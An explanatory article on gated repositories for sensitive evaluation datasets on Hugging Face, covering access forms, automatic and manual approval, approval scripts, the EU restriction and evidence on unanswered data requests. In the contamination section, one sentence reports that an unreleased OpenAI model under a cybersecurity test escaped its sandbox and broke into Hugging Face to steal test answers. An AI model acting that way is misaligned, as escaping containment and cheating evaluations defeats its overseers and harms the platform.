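# Gated access to sensitive datasets on Hugging Face and similar platforms

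## What a gated repository is and why evaluation data is put behind one

A gated repository is a folder on a data-sharing website that anyone can see listed, but only users who have been granted access can open or download its files. The person or organisation that uploads the folder sets the conditions. A visitor may have to accept terms, fill in a form or wait for approval. Researchers gate many kinds of material, including evaluation sets, which are collections of questions or tasks used to measure what an AI model can or will do. Some of these sets involve biology, chemistry, cyberattacks or harmful requests.

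A hub is a website that hosts models and datasets for others to find and download. The best known is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. According to its *Hub documentation*, it hosts over one million public datasets, about fifteen times the 65,761 analysed in *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024). That paper describes the hub as a "model marketplace", a platform where users supply the AI systems and data that other users download. The uploader therefore normally decides whether to gate a dataset, using a setting the company provides.

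Each model or dataset on the hub sits in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change to its files. A dataset's repository usually includes a dataset card, the public description page that visitors see first. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* recommends that uploaders use the card to explain the dataset's contents, intended use and likely biases. A block of settings at the top of the card's source file gives the licence and language and adds tags that help people find the dataset. The uploader of a gated dataset also defines the access form in this block.

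### Public, gated and private

A dataset on Hugging Face can be in one of three states of visibility.

| State | Who sees the listing | Who reads the card | Who browses the rows | Who downloads the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Gated | Anyone | Anyone | Users with granted access | Users with granted access |
| Private | Owner and chosen members | Owner and chosen members | Owner and chosen members, on a paid plan | Owner and chosen members |

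Hugging Face shows a dataset's contents in the browser as a table, a hundred rows to a page, and Hugging Face's *Data Studio* explains how to search that table for a word or run database queries on it. Someone can read a whole test of a few hundred questions this way without downloading anything, so a gate that covered only downloads would protect very little. One uploader asked for open browsing with gated downloads in the forum thread *After Gated user access was enabled the huggingface not showing Dataset Viewer*. The reply was that Hugging Face would have to create a new setting, separate from the gate.

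The dataset card stays public even when the files are gated, so any sample questions the uploader includes in it are public too.

Private repositories do not appear in other users' search results. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an outsider who visits the address gets a "404 - Repo not found" error. If an uploader makes a gated dataset private, outsiders get this error even if the uploader then approves them through the access form.

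If an evaluation set is completely private, other researchers cannot find it, rerun it or check its questions for mistakes. A gate lets the uploader describe the test publicly and invite access requests while holding back the questions.

### Reasons for gating an evaluation set

Uploaders gate tests for several purposes, and a gate that serves one may do nothing for another.

The most serious reason for gating evaluation data is hazard. Some evaluation sets are hazard-adjacent, meaning they are close to knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm but do not necessarily contain it. To test whether a model would assist with dangerous laboratory work, a researcher has to write questions about that work, and usually the correct answers too, to grade the model's replies. The result is a small, expert-checked collection of material that the same researcher would not want a model to give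 out. How much a list of short questions and answers would help anyone is debatable, and presumably varies a good deal between sets.

Hugging Face treats gating as a way to manage risk. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, when the community flags a model as high risk, the company may make it less prominent on the site, ask for a gate, ask the uploader to make it private, or disable access. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023, Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, counted "gating access to artifacts" among its technical safeguards. The newsletter's list is about models, however, so it supports gating a hazardous test only by extension. Unlike a model, which can produce new harmful material on request, a test contains only what its writers put in it.

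Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a concern even when the questions are harmless. Developers train language models on text that automated programs called crawlers collect from the web. If a test is on an open page, a crawler may collect it, and a later model may then get a misleadingly high score by answering from memory.

A related problem arises during the test itself, when the model can search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides this into levels. At the mildest level, the search results contain addresses that reveal the name of the test or the identifiers of its questions. At the worst, the model retrieves a page with both the question and its correct answer, and only has to look the answer up. A gate can keep the answer file away from a search tool that has not been granted access. It does not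 prevent the mildest level, because a gated dataset's listing and card remain on the open web. An access form also does not protect against a break-in at the hub. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

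An uploader may also want to know who holds the data. Hugging Face's *Organizations* recommends access requests to any organisation that needs to track access because of licensing or privacy issues. The hub lists everyone who has requested access, with their email address and the time of the request. An uploader can use the list to tell every holder that a question is wrong, or to ask them to delete a withdrawn version. The list is useful mainly after the data has been shared, and does not itself restrict access.

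Uploaders also have duties to other people. A test built from a publisher's exam questions comes with the publisher's terms, and one built from medical records comes with obligations to the patients. Privacy can need its own rule even when copyright is waived. The dataset card of *Common Voice*, a collection of speech recordings that volunteers gave to the Mozilla Foundation, requires users to agree not to try to identify the speakers. Common Voice (2026) released a set of spoken digits on Mozilla's own data platform with the same prohibition, although those recordings carry a CC0 dedication, which waives copyright.

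### Why one gate does not suit every reason

Suppose a university group has written a test of 600 questions about laboratory work. Fifty of the questions concern dangerous pathogens, and another hundred come from a publisher that permits only non-commercial use. The group also wants to keep the whole test out of training data.

A login is enough to keep ordinary crawlers from copying the questions. These crawlers follow links and copy what they find, but they have no account on the hub and do not accept terms. The group can therefore use automatic approval, in which the hub grants access as soon as a user submits the form, and it does not need to know who the users are. A login does not stop an AI agent that operates a browser under its owner's account, because the agent can get whatever its owner can. It also does not stop an approved user from reposting the questions on an open page, where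 crawlers will find them, so the group would want a term forbidding reposting.

For the publisher's hundred questions, the group should also get each user's name and a statement that the use is non-commercial. This is a self-declaration, meaning that nobody checks it against outside evidence. It may well satisfy the publisher, who wants users to know the terms and wants someone to complain to if they break them.

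Neither arrangement does much to protect the fifty pathogen questions. The group is worried about a determined person, who will open an account, tick the box and type a plausible reason. To stop that person, the group needs identity proofing, which uses documents or institutional records to establish that the account belongs to a particular real person, and some evidence of what that person intends to do. Errors also matter more here, because the gate has failed if one wrong person obtains the questions, whereas a few false names only make the contact list slightly worse.

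Such checks take time, and a gate covers a whole repository, so the group would do better to split the questions between two repositories. It could check each applicant for the fifty dangerous questions and require only a login and agreement to a page of terms for the other 550. With a single repository, a student who wants only the harmless questions would have to go through vetting meant for the dangerous ones. More likely, the group would drop the vetting because it is a nuisance, and anyone with a login could get the dangerous questions.

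Gates on models vary in a similar way. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, annotators marked whether a gated model required users to share only a username and email address or had other requirements, such as further information or specific terms. The researchers describe requiring only these contact details as common. Their categories record what a gate requires, but not whether anyone checks the information users provide.

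### Where access requests came from

The early examples of gating on Hugging Face concern privacy and licences, and the company did not design the gate around hazardous tests. In the forum thread *How to customize the "User Access requests" message?*, the reply offered version 7.0 of Common Voice as the example to follow when wording the message that applicants see. That gate was meant to get each user to promise not to identify the speakers.

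By August 2022, some image-generating models were also gated under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets people use a model freely but prohibits certain harmful uses. That month Hugging Face staff revised the wording of these gates, in one case to make it "more serious about license". In 2023 the company spoke publicly of risk, in the newsletter and in Delangue's testimony.

Meta used a gate for commercial purposes when it released the language model Llama 2, in July 2023 according to Osborne and colleagues. Users had to apply on Meta's own website, and Hugging Face's *Gated models* cites the release as an example of an uploader handling requests outside the hub. Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Meta's use of the term "open source". His own phrase for what Meta had released, "resources available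 to some users under some conditions", also describes a gated repository well.

Hugging Face now lists early access to research models, ahead of a wider release, as a common use of gating. The stakes there are also low, since a model that reaches the wrong person a month early embarrasses its developer. Gating was made for promises, licences and previews, but people who publish tests related to hazards now use it too, and they need more from it.

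### The parts of a gate

Gating works the same way whatever the uploader's reason for using it. The visitor logs in, agrees to share a username and email address with the uploader, and fills in a form with any further questions the uploader has added. Under automatic approval, the hub grants access at once; under manual approval, the request waits until the uploader accepts or rejects it. When the visitor downloads the files, the hub checks that their account has been granted access. Being logged in is enough for this check in a browser, but a program has to present an access token, a secret string that lets it act on the hub as a particular user.

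Access always goes to an individual account, never to an organisation, so each researcher at a university has to apply separately. An uploader can use the form to ask whether an account belongs to the researcher it names, and can investigate when deciding requests by hand, but the download check does not verify this.

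## The access form and automatic approval

Datasets on Hugging Face are ungated by default. To gate one, the uploader clicks "Enable Access request" on the dataset's settings page. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, the new gate approves requests automatically unless the uploader switches it to manual approval. An uploader who changes nothing else therefore gets a click-through gate, which gives the files to any account holder who agrees to share their username and email address.

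### From the dataset page to the files

A visitor to the dataset's page sees a notice headed "You need to agree to share your contact information to access this dataset". Below the heading are a standard line about accepting the conditions and any message the uploader has written. Visitors who have not logged in see the same text, but with a link to log in or sign up instead of the form. One uploader on Hugging Face uses the message to explain that the dataset is gated to keep it off the open web, so that it does not leak into the training data of language models.

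Visitors may also see the names of files they cannot open. Hugging Face lists the files of one gated dataset under the note "You can list files but not access them". Uploaders should therefore choose file names as carefully as they write the dataset card, because any visitor who saw a file named after a pathogen would know what its questions were about.

After logging in, the visitor fills in any extra fields and clicks a button that reads "Agree and send request to access repo". Under automatic approval the hub grants access at once, although the button's wording suggests that somebody will consider the request. Hugging Face accepts these requests only from a browser, so a researcher whose script is blocked by the gate has to open the dataset's page and submit the request there.

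Requesting access adds the user to a list that the uploader can download. Each entry includes the user's username, profile name and email address, the status of the request, and the times of the request and the decision. Under automatic approval, the status is "accepted" from the start, and the two times should be almost the same. The user's answers to any extra questions appear in the repository's settings.

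The six items do not include the terms. If an uploader adds a ban on reposting in March, someone who clicked in January never agreed to it, but nothing in their entry except the date indicates this. To work out which wording that person saw, the uploader has to check the dataset card's edit history. For gated models, Hugging Face now offers a reset, which removes a user's access, notifies them by email and makes them accept the current terms before they can apply again. The uploader can add a reason of up to 200 characters.

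Automatic approval also makes the list easy to forget, because the settings for email notifications about new requests appear only when the uploader chooses manual approval. Hugging Face lets uploaders withdraw someone's access in either mode, but under automatic approval that person has probably downloaded the files by then.

Members of the organisation that hosts a dataset skip the form by default. The organisation can require them to apply, but its administrators and the repository's creator keep direct access. For a university account with several hundred members, the default leaves a large gap in any record of who holds the data.

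### What the uploader can change

The uploader turns on the gate in the repository's settings but writes the form in the settings block of the dataset card. A dataset with no card can therefore have only the default form. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found cards for only about 71% of the 1,028,533 public datasets created by 2 September 2026. The Hugging Face user who explained where to write the form, in the forum thread *How to customize the "User Access requests" message?*, thought it would make more sense to put the message in the repository's settings too.

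The settings block can contain the following lines.

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `extra_gated_heading` | The heading of the notice |
| `extra_gated_description` | The text that introduces the form, such as how long a decision will take |
| `extra_gated_prompt` | The message or terms that the visitor reads before agreeing |
| `extra_gated_button_content` | The words on the button |
| `extra_gated_fields` | The extra questions |
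| `extra_gated_eu_disallowed` | Whether the gate turns away visitors in the European Union |

Each extra question has one of five types: a single line of text, a checkbox, a date, a list of countries or a drop-down menu with options the uploader writes. None of these lets the applicant attach a document.

Hugging Face's sample form has fields for company name, country, date and purpose, and a checkbox for non-commercial use. Under its message, users agree not to conduct experiments that harm human subjects. Some uploaders write much less, and one gate's whole message is "You agree to use the dataset." That gate collects visitors' contact details but gives no information about the data or its permitted uses.

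### The restriction on users in the European Union

Uploaders can also block users in the European Union by setting `extra_gated_eu_disallowed` to `true`. Hugging Face suggests doing so when a dataset's licence or terms of use prohibit distribution there. The setting works only on gated datasets. *Hugging Face Gated Datasets*, an entry in an online catalogue, dates the guidance to 18 August 2025. The EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply that same month, though Hugging Face does not give the Act as a reason.

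The hub works out where a user is from their IP address, regardless of how they answer a "Country" question on the form. This is the only part of the default gate that checks a fact about the requester beyond their account.

The location check uses where an applicant's connection appears to be, which may not be what the licence restricts. It would turn away a Canadian student on an exchange in Vienna but admit an employee of a Portuguese company working from its office in Brazil. Those results are roughly right if the licence prohibits sending the data into the EU. If it instead excludes companies based in the EU, both decisions would be wrong, and the uploader would need to ask applicants who they work for.

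### An example form for laboratory questions

Suppose the university group from the earlier example has put its fifty pathogen questions in a separate repository and is now gating the other 550 with automatic approval. The form has to cover the publisher's non-commercial condition and the group's wish to keep the questions out of training data. The settings block might look like this:

```yaml
---
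extra_gated_heading: "Accept the terms to download the laboratory questions"
extra_gated_description: "You will get access as soon as you submit this form."
extra_gated_prompt: "Do not repost these questions or train models on them. Non-commercial use only."
extra_gated_button_content: "Accept and get access"
extra_gated_fields:
  Full name: text
  University or employer: text
  Country: country
  Date by which I will delete my copy: date_picker
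  I want the questions in order to:
    type: select
    options:
      - Test a model
      - Check the questions for mistakes
      - label: Something else
        value: other
  My use is non-commercial: checkbox
  I will not repost the questions or train models on them: checkbox
---
```

When somebody submits the form, the group receives a mixture of facts from the hub's own records and statements from the applicant.

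| What the group receives | Where it comes from | Checked or self-declared |
|---|---|---|
| Username | The account that clicked | Checked by the platform |
| Email address | The account's record | Supplied by the platform |
| Time of the request | The hub's clock | Checked by the platform |
| Profile name | The account's record | Self-declared |
| Full name | Typed by the applicant | Self-declared |
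| University or employer | Typed by the applicant | Self-declared |
| Country | Chosen from a standard list | Self-declared |
| Deletion date | Chosen from a calendar | Self-declared |
| Purpose | Chosen from the group's three options | Self-declared |
| Non-commercial use | A ticked box | Self-declared |
| No reposting or training | A ticked box | Self-declared |

The platform's checks establish which account submitted the form and when, but not who was using the account. The country list ensures that applicants name a real country, but not that it is their own. The deletion date and the last checkbox are promises about the future, so nobody can check them on the day of the request.

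Under automatic approval, the answers don't affect the outcome. An applicant who chooses "Something else" gets the same files just as quickly as one who chooses "Test a model". Hugging Face advises applicants to fill out the form as completely as possible to help the uploader decide, but the uploader makes no decision in this mode. The answers are useful only later, if the group wants to write to people at a particular university or complain to someone who reposted the data.

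The group could therefore shorten its form. Every extra question takes honest applicants a little time, and a dishonest applicant can answer it with almost no effort. The two checkboxes are still worth keeping because each makes the applicant look at a rule they might otherwise miss. The name and employer give the publisher someone to complain to. The country question has no use here, and the deletion date has little use unless somebody at the university intends to send reminders.

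The repository with the fifty pathogen questions would need manual approval instead, so that somebody reads the answers before the hub releases the files.

### How common gates are

*Hugging Face Gated Datasets* describes gated repositories as an increasingly common way to share datasets under conditions, but good figures are scarce. The count by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues does not separate gated datasets from the rest. They could not retrieve any edit history for 4.6% of the datasets, and explain that uploaders had deleted, gated or made private some repositories during the collection. Because the 4.6% combines these three causes, it does not show how many datasets are gated.

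The best figures are for models rather than datasets, and they come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Shayne Longpre and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee led the paper's nine authors, four of whom work at Hugging Face. The team used the company's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and took the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks. This gave 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators recorded whether each model was gated and what its gate required.

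*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Models labelled "accept conditions" accounted for 2.4%, and models labelled "use conditions + share info" accounted for 1.2%. Both shares rounded to zero up to 2022.

The annotators had two options, contact details only or other requirements, but the results use different labels, so it is hard to tell how often gates require more than contact details. Gates with other requirements account for about a third of gated downloads if the label "use conditions + share info" refers to them, and about two thirds if it refers to gates that require only contact details.

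The paper describes gating as on the rise, which is true when 2025 is compared with the whole period before it. But the "accept conditions" group had 3.3% of downloads in 2024, so its share fell in the latest year. Because these figures are shares of downloads, one very popular model, such as one in Meta's gated Llama series, counts for more than thousands of obscure ones. If gates put some users off, the figures also understate how many models have a gate.

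None of this applies directly to datasets, because a company that gates a popular model may want customers to accept a commercial licence, while a research group that gates a test usually has other concerns.

Outside Hugging Face, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) surveyed 172 datasets about how people learn. Anyone could download 130 of them directly. Another 24 (14.0%) required the user to log in, which is close to what automatic approval requires, and 18 (10.5%) were available on request. About a quarter of the datasets therefore had some barrier to access, in a field where the data often concerns students.

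Datasets on hazardous subjects are not always gated either. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of prompts that ask AI models for malicious code, and lists one of them, MOCHA, as a gated release on Hugging Face. MOCHA's creators put only the test questions there and share the 10,084 training prompts on request. The review lists six of the other collections as distributed through the code-sharing site GitHub.

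### Whether gated data is still open

Some advocates of open data object to click-through gates. The AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI, keeps a catalogue of open datasets. On the project's GitHub page, deanwampler argued in *Decide on requirements for extra_gated_fields field and implications for what it means* that a dataset is not "open" in the usual sense if its users must first sign terms, and that the catalogue should exclude such datasets by default.

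That post wrongly describes the form as blocking access to a dataset's metadata as well as its files. The card and its settings block are public. But the gate does inconvenience people who would never misuse the data. They need an account, cannot use the data anonymously, and have to give an email address to an uploader who may be a stranger. A teacher who wants thirty students to try a dataset has to get all of them to register and click through the form.

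The objection is stronger because automatic approval lets in everyone who requests access, including anyone who means to break the terms. On this view, the uploader has given up some openness without gaining any security.

Even if the point about security is right, the gate can still be useful. deanwampler acknowledged a grey area, where a dataset is mostly free to use but its creator wants to prevent some uses or make sure that users know its limitations. A gate works well for this kind of notice because users can easily overlook a licence file, but they can't get past the form without at least seeing the terms. The uploader also gets a record of which accounts agreed to them.

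*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open language models from Switzerland, distributed through a gated download that "records assent to the acceptable-use policy". The paper does not claim that the developers' release practices are legally sufficient. This is sensible, because the record shows only that an account accepted the policy, not what its owner did next.

Apertus also shows that an open licence and open access are separate. Its developers released the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, but gated them. The gated dataset whose file list is visible to everyone has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Removing that gate would make the files easier to get, but a company still could not use them in a product. Excluding every gated repository from a catalogue would leave out Apertus, and the compilers would still have to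 check the licences of everything else.

The gate also gives the uploader a contact list. It stops ordinary crawlers, but a person who wants a particular dataset needs only a minute to get through it.

Older ways of restricting data can be much less open than automatic approval. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* reports that its researchers failed to obtain 17 of the 35 datasets that were supposed to be available on request. In twelve cases the owner never replied, and in three the owner refused. One owner took more than a month, and in the remaining case none of the listed email addresses worked. Automatic approval doesn't depend on the owner answering, so a dataset stays available to anyone who requests it even if its uploader has changed jobs or lost interest.

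For the group's 550 harmless questions, the gate therefore seems worth the small burden on users. An uploader gets much less from a gate whose message is only "You agree to use the dataset". Users face the same burden but learn nothing from the message, so the objection applies almost in full.

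## Manual approval by the uploader

Under manual approval, which the university group would use for its fifty pathogen questions, Hugging Face lists the access requests and provides buttons to accept or reject them. The group has to decide who qualifies, find time to review requests and judge whether applicants are telling the truth.

### From request to decision

When a visitor submits the form, Hugging Face adds the request to a list called "pending". It emails the uploader about new requests, either immediately or once a day. If an organisation hosts the dataset, the emails go by default to its first five administrators. At a large university these could be IT staff who have never heard of the test, so the group should have the emails sent to an address its own members read.

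The reviewer sees the applicant's account details and answers to the form. Suppose an applicant writes that she is a doctoral student in microbiology, names her university and gives a personal email address. The hub offers no evidence that this is true. The reviewer could find her on the university's website, write to the address listed there and ask her supervisor about the project. If each check takes fifteen minutes, forty requests a month will take ten hours.

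The uploader can take any of these actions:

| Action | Effect on the user | Can the user apply again? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Gets access | No need |
| Reject | Gets no access, or loses it | No |
| Cancel an approval | Loses access and returns to the pending list | No need, because the original request is still open |
| Add access | Gets access without having applied | No need |
| Reset (for models) | Loses access and receives an email | Yes, after agreeing to the terms again |

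The uploader can reject someone long after accepting them, and Hugging Face warns users that this can happen without notice. A rejected user can no longer download the files but keeps any copies they already have. An uploader who only has doubts about a user would do better to cancel the approval, because a rejection also stops the user from reapplying.

Adding people directly is convenient for colleagues the group already knows. But these colleagues have not submitted the form, so the group has no record that they agreed to the terms and should get their agreement another way.

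### What a rejected user can do

A rejected user sees a notice on the dataset's page that its authors have rejected the request, and cannot submit another request. The uploader can change the decision, but the user has to find another way to contact them.

Rejection is hard on people who have only made mistakes on the form. The Stanford Shah Lab, which gates several medical models and asks applicants about their ethics training, described the problem on Hugging Face's forum in 2025. The lab was rejecting people for errors in their forms, but the website had no box for explaining why. The lab could attach a reason through a program, but the applicant did not see it. The lab also found no way for these people to resubmit.

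The reset solves much of this problem for models, since the user gets an explanation and a new form. As of June 2026, Hugging Face's guidance on gated datasets did not mention a reset. Even for models, only the uploader can start one. Some people have asked for a reset on the public discussion page of SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images and video, after Meta refused them access. In *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, zrcml123 suspected that the original form was incomplete. Another user, stone0218, listed an employer, a job title and a planned commercial use in *reset of SAM 3.1 access request*. Anyone can read these appeals, whereas the form would have sent the same details only to Meta.

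### Records, members and group collections

The uploader can download a list of requests, called an access report. Under manual approval, it shows how long each applicant waited for a decision, but not who made the decision or why. If several people share the reviewing, they need to keep their own notes so that a new reviewer can find out why a colleague turned somebody down.

If an organisation makes its own members apply, most of them join the same queue as outsiders, including those who can edit its repositories. The exceptions are the organisation's administrators, the repository's creator, and the administrators of any resource group (a set of repositories with its own access permissions) that the repository belongs to. The option is worth turning on for the pathogen questions, because a colleague in another department needs them no more than an outsider does.

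Organisations with a paid plan can also approve or reject access requests for many repositories at once. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes collections of models and datasets in which a user can request access from any repository's page and, if the organisation approves, gets access to all of them, "including future ones". The organisation must own everything in the collection, and each repository can belong to only one such collection. Similarly, one request to Meta led to access to all versions of Llama 2.

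A group collection saves work when the same people should have access to everything in it. It would be a mistake for the university group's two repositories, because approval for the harmless questions would also cover the dangerous ones. Approval also extends to repositories added later, so if the group adds a more hazardous test next year, everyone it has already approved will get that test without being reviewed for it.

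### Scripted approval

A program can decide requests as well. It needs an access token with permission to change the repository, and it can then read the pending list and accept, reject or add users. A short Python script is enough:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

api = HfApi()
repo = "example-university/restricted-questions"

for request in api.list_pending_access_requests(repo, repo_type="dataset"):
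    if request.email and request.email.endswith("@example.edu"):
        api.accept_access_request(repo, request.username, repo_type="dataset")
```

This script accepts every applicant whose email address ends in the university's domain and leaves the rest for a person to consider. If the group runs it every ten minutes, a student at the university gets the pathogen questions within that time, and nobody reads why they wanted them. The repository is still set to manual approval, but for applicants with a university address it works like automatic approval with a short delay.

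Approving people by their email address is stricter than automatic approval because it keeps out strangers, but an email address is weak evidence of what someone intends to do.

Scripts can also carry out decisions that people have made elsewhere. Hugging Face suggests that uploaders with demanding screening requirements ask for each applicant's Hugging Face username during their own process, then use a script to accept the accounts that passed. Other uploaders use a script to admit people who have paid. In both cases the quality of the check depends on the outside process.

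An applicant cannot tell from the gate whether a person or a script will decide on a request. So when researchers write that a dataset requires manual approval, readers learn little about how carefully anyone vets its users unless they also know who reviews requests and what the criteria are.

### Meta's separate process for Llama

Meta ran its own approval process for Llama 2 alongside the hub's. Users had to apply on Meta's website and then submit a second form on the hub with the same email address, so that Meta could match the two. In the message on the gate, *Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face*, Meta promised to process requests in one or two days.

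Meta's form, *Request Access to Llama Models*, asks for more than the hub's default form. It asks for the applicant's legal name, date of birth and full organisation name "with all corporate identifiers". Applicants enter these details themselves, so they are self-declarations unless Meta compares them with other records.

Meta has since simplified the process for people who want the models from Hugging Face. They now fill in their details on the hub, and Meta's *Hugging Face* says the company's review may take "up to a few days". People whose planned use is unclear or prohibited under the licence can email Meta. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company considers these requests case by case.

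Approval on a developer's own website does not guarantee approval on Hugging Face. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao had permission for academic research through Meta's website but still could not open the files on Hugging Face. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, another user had obtained the model directly from Meta, but Meta refused their request on Hugging Face. Other forum users replied that the two approvals were independent and that Hugging Face did not normally intervene.

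Meta gives little explanation of its refusals. *Access request FAQ*, posted on the hub by samuelselvan for Meta's Llama organisation, answers "Why was my request rejected?" by saying that Llama 3 is available everywhere except in comprehensively sanctioned jurisdictions. That does not explain why Meta rejected a student in France, who started the thread *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*. The student wanted the models for an online course, was rejected in under thirty seconds and concluded that no human had reviewed the request. This seems likely given the speed, although the thread does not show what rule Meta was applying.

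### Evidence on delay and silence

Hugging Face tells users that manual approval can take longer than automatic approval, but sets no deadline. In the forum thread *Reasonable time to wait for access request approval?*, a master's student could not start a final project because a request was still pending. Someone replied that the wait is usually from a few hours to more than a week. Another person's email to the uploader did not get through.

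Some delays end after the requester sends a reminder. The user anjansastry had waited a few days for access to TeleLogs, a gated evaluation set from a team at Huawei, and posted a polite note titled *Access request pending review* on its discussion page. The team replied that it had granted access.

These anecdotes cannot show how often requests fail, because people who get access promptly have little reason to post about it. Hugging Face could calculate typical waits from its request and decision times, but it does not seem to have published any figures.

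Researchers have measured response rates for a related promise, the statement in a scientific paper that its data are "available on request". The largest of these studies, *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022), examined all 3,556 articles that BioMed Central published in its 333 open-access journals in January 2019. The publisher requires a statement about data availability, and 3,416 of the articles had one. In 1,792 of these, the authors had indicated that they would share their data, so Gabelica and her colleagues asked them for it.

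Of the 1,792 authors, 254 (14%) replied and 122 (6.8%) supplied the data. *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (Gabelica, 2021), the doctoral thesis on which the study is based, describes the method in more detail. The requests went out between January and May 2021, about two years after publication. Authors who did not answer received one reminder. The researchers were willing to sign confidentiality agreements and send official letters, but did not look for a new address when an email bounced.

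About 1,540 authors never replied, which accounts for most of the failures, and 132 replied but did not supply the data. Nearly half of those who replied shared their data.

Other studies have found higher rates, partly because they asked for different things.

| Study | What the researchers asked for | Requests | Replies | Successful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | The raw data | 1,792 | 14% | 6.8% |
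| *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* | The raw data | 38 | 42% | 16% |
| Archer and colleagues | Whether the authors would share their data | 419 | 33% | 10% said yes |
| Müller and colleagues | Unpublished results or clarifications | 377 | 52% | 29% |

*Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* (2016) is a small study in which only six of 38 authors provided data. For *Data sharing statements* (2025), Archer, Barks and colleagues wrote to authors in cardiology and other medical fields. Their abstract reports that 31% of authors "ultimately provided access", but this is 43 of the 137 who replied, and the researchers did not ask anyone to send data. Another 49 authors said they would share under certain conditions.

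Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, had the most success. They asked brain-imaging researchers for summary results, which are easier to share than individual patients' records. They also searched for new addresses when emails bounced and sent up to two reminders.

The 6.8% figure is probably too low for a gated dataset. An author who receives an email two years after publication has to find the files, remove anything that identifies patients and perhaps ask a hospital for permission. An uploader on Hugging Face has already prepared the files and can grant access with a click. The uploader also chose to review requests, whereas BioMed Central's authors had to write a statement to get published. Requests on the hub stay on a list, so they are harder to lose than emails.

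The hub may be worse in other ways. A popular dataset can attract hundreds of requests, while most authors in these studies received only one. Authors who ignore a request also break a published promise to share, whereas a gated dataset may come with no such promise. Even that promise may have little effect. In *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) reminded four authors who had refused to share their data that their journal required it, and none changed their answer.

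The finding most likely to carry over is that unanswered requests are a bigger problem than refused ones. Leaving requests for the pathogen questions unanswered keeps the files from people who should not have them, but also from researchers who want to check whether the test is any good.

### Uploader discretion or a central committee

Some data platforms outside the hub give access decisions to a committee. The main reasons to leave them to the uploader are knowledge and speed. The person who wrote a question about a pathogen is well placed to judge how dangerous the question is and whether an applicant's project makes sense, and does not have to wait for a meeting. In an earlier survey of 619 clinical trials, Gabelica did not pursue any data that required formal approval, because such requests had taken years and could still end in an unexplained refusal.

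However, uploaders may have a personal interest in refusing access. An outside researcher who finds mistakes in a test may embarrass the people who wrote it, and Gabelica lists fear of this among the reasons researchers withhold data. On Hugging Face, an uploader can reject a critic's request without giving a reason, and the critic cannot appeal to anyone else.

Müller and colleagues found that the odds of a reply were about eight times as high when someone on the team knew the author. A reviewer guarding hazardous material has some reason to trust a familiar name, but relying on familiarity puts a capable scientist at a little-known university at a disadvantage. A committee with written criteria could more easily treat both applicants alike, and it could have appeals heard by a member who didn't make the original decision.

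Reviewing requests consistently is difficult even for a large company. In the thread *Resubmit Model Card for LLaMA 3.1 / 3.2 on Hugging Face*, a user reported that Meta had rejected requests for two versions of Llama but approved one for a third. The user blamed badly completed forms, and had written to Meta but received no reply.

The strongest argument for a committee is that a doctoral student or junior researcher often manages the requests and then leaves when the project ends. Müller and colleagues found that the odds of a reply were less than half as high when they used the email address printed in the paper, which they attribute partly to staff turnover. They suggest a shared laboratory address, which would work equally well for notifications from the hub.

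If nobody reviews access requests, a dataset is private in practice, even though people can still apply through its page. The remaining staff may then be tempted to switch to automatic approval to stop the complaints.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes a partial remedy in service accounts, which organisations on its Enterprise plan have been able to create since June 2026. These accounts belong to the organisation, so a script can keep running after its author leaves. The script can continue to apply a rule about email addresses, but a person must still make any calls to supervisors.

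A committee also costs money, and somebody has to employ its members. Archer and colleagues argue that individual researchers and journals should not bear the burden of data sharing alone, and that people who request data or want to share it should seek funding for the work. Of the cardiology statements they analysed, 79% left access to a particular person or group and 13% used a formal platform. None of these studies tests whether committees make better decisions than uploaders.

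For the fifty pathogen questions, a committee still seems the better choice. A wrong approval is hard to undo once someone has downloaded the files, and most honest applicants can tolerate a few weeks' delay. The committee could decide on requests at the university and have one member enter its decisions on Hugging Face. If the group cannot get a committee, it could write down its criteria, have two people agree on each approval and ask a third to hear appeals. It should also name the person who will take over access requests when the project's funding runs out.

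## Token-based downloads and where the control ends

If the committee approves the doctoral student in microbiology who applied for the fifty pathogen questions, she can read them in a browser. To test a model on them, she needs a program that fetches the questions using an access token. Hugging Face checks the token and her approval before it sends the file. Once the file is on her computer, Hugging Face has no further control over it.

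### From approval to files

The student creates a token in her account settings and copies it straight away, because the website will not show it again. She then gives it to her program:

```python
from huggingface_hub import hf_hub_download

path = hf_hub_download(
    repo_id="example-university/restricted-questions",
    filename="questions.csv",
    repo_type="dataset",
    token="hf_...",
)
```

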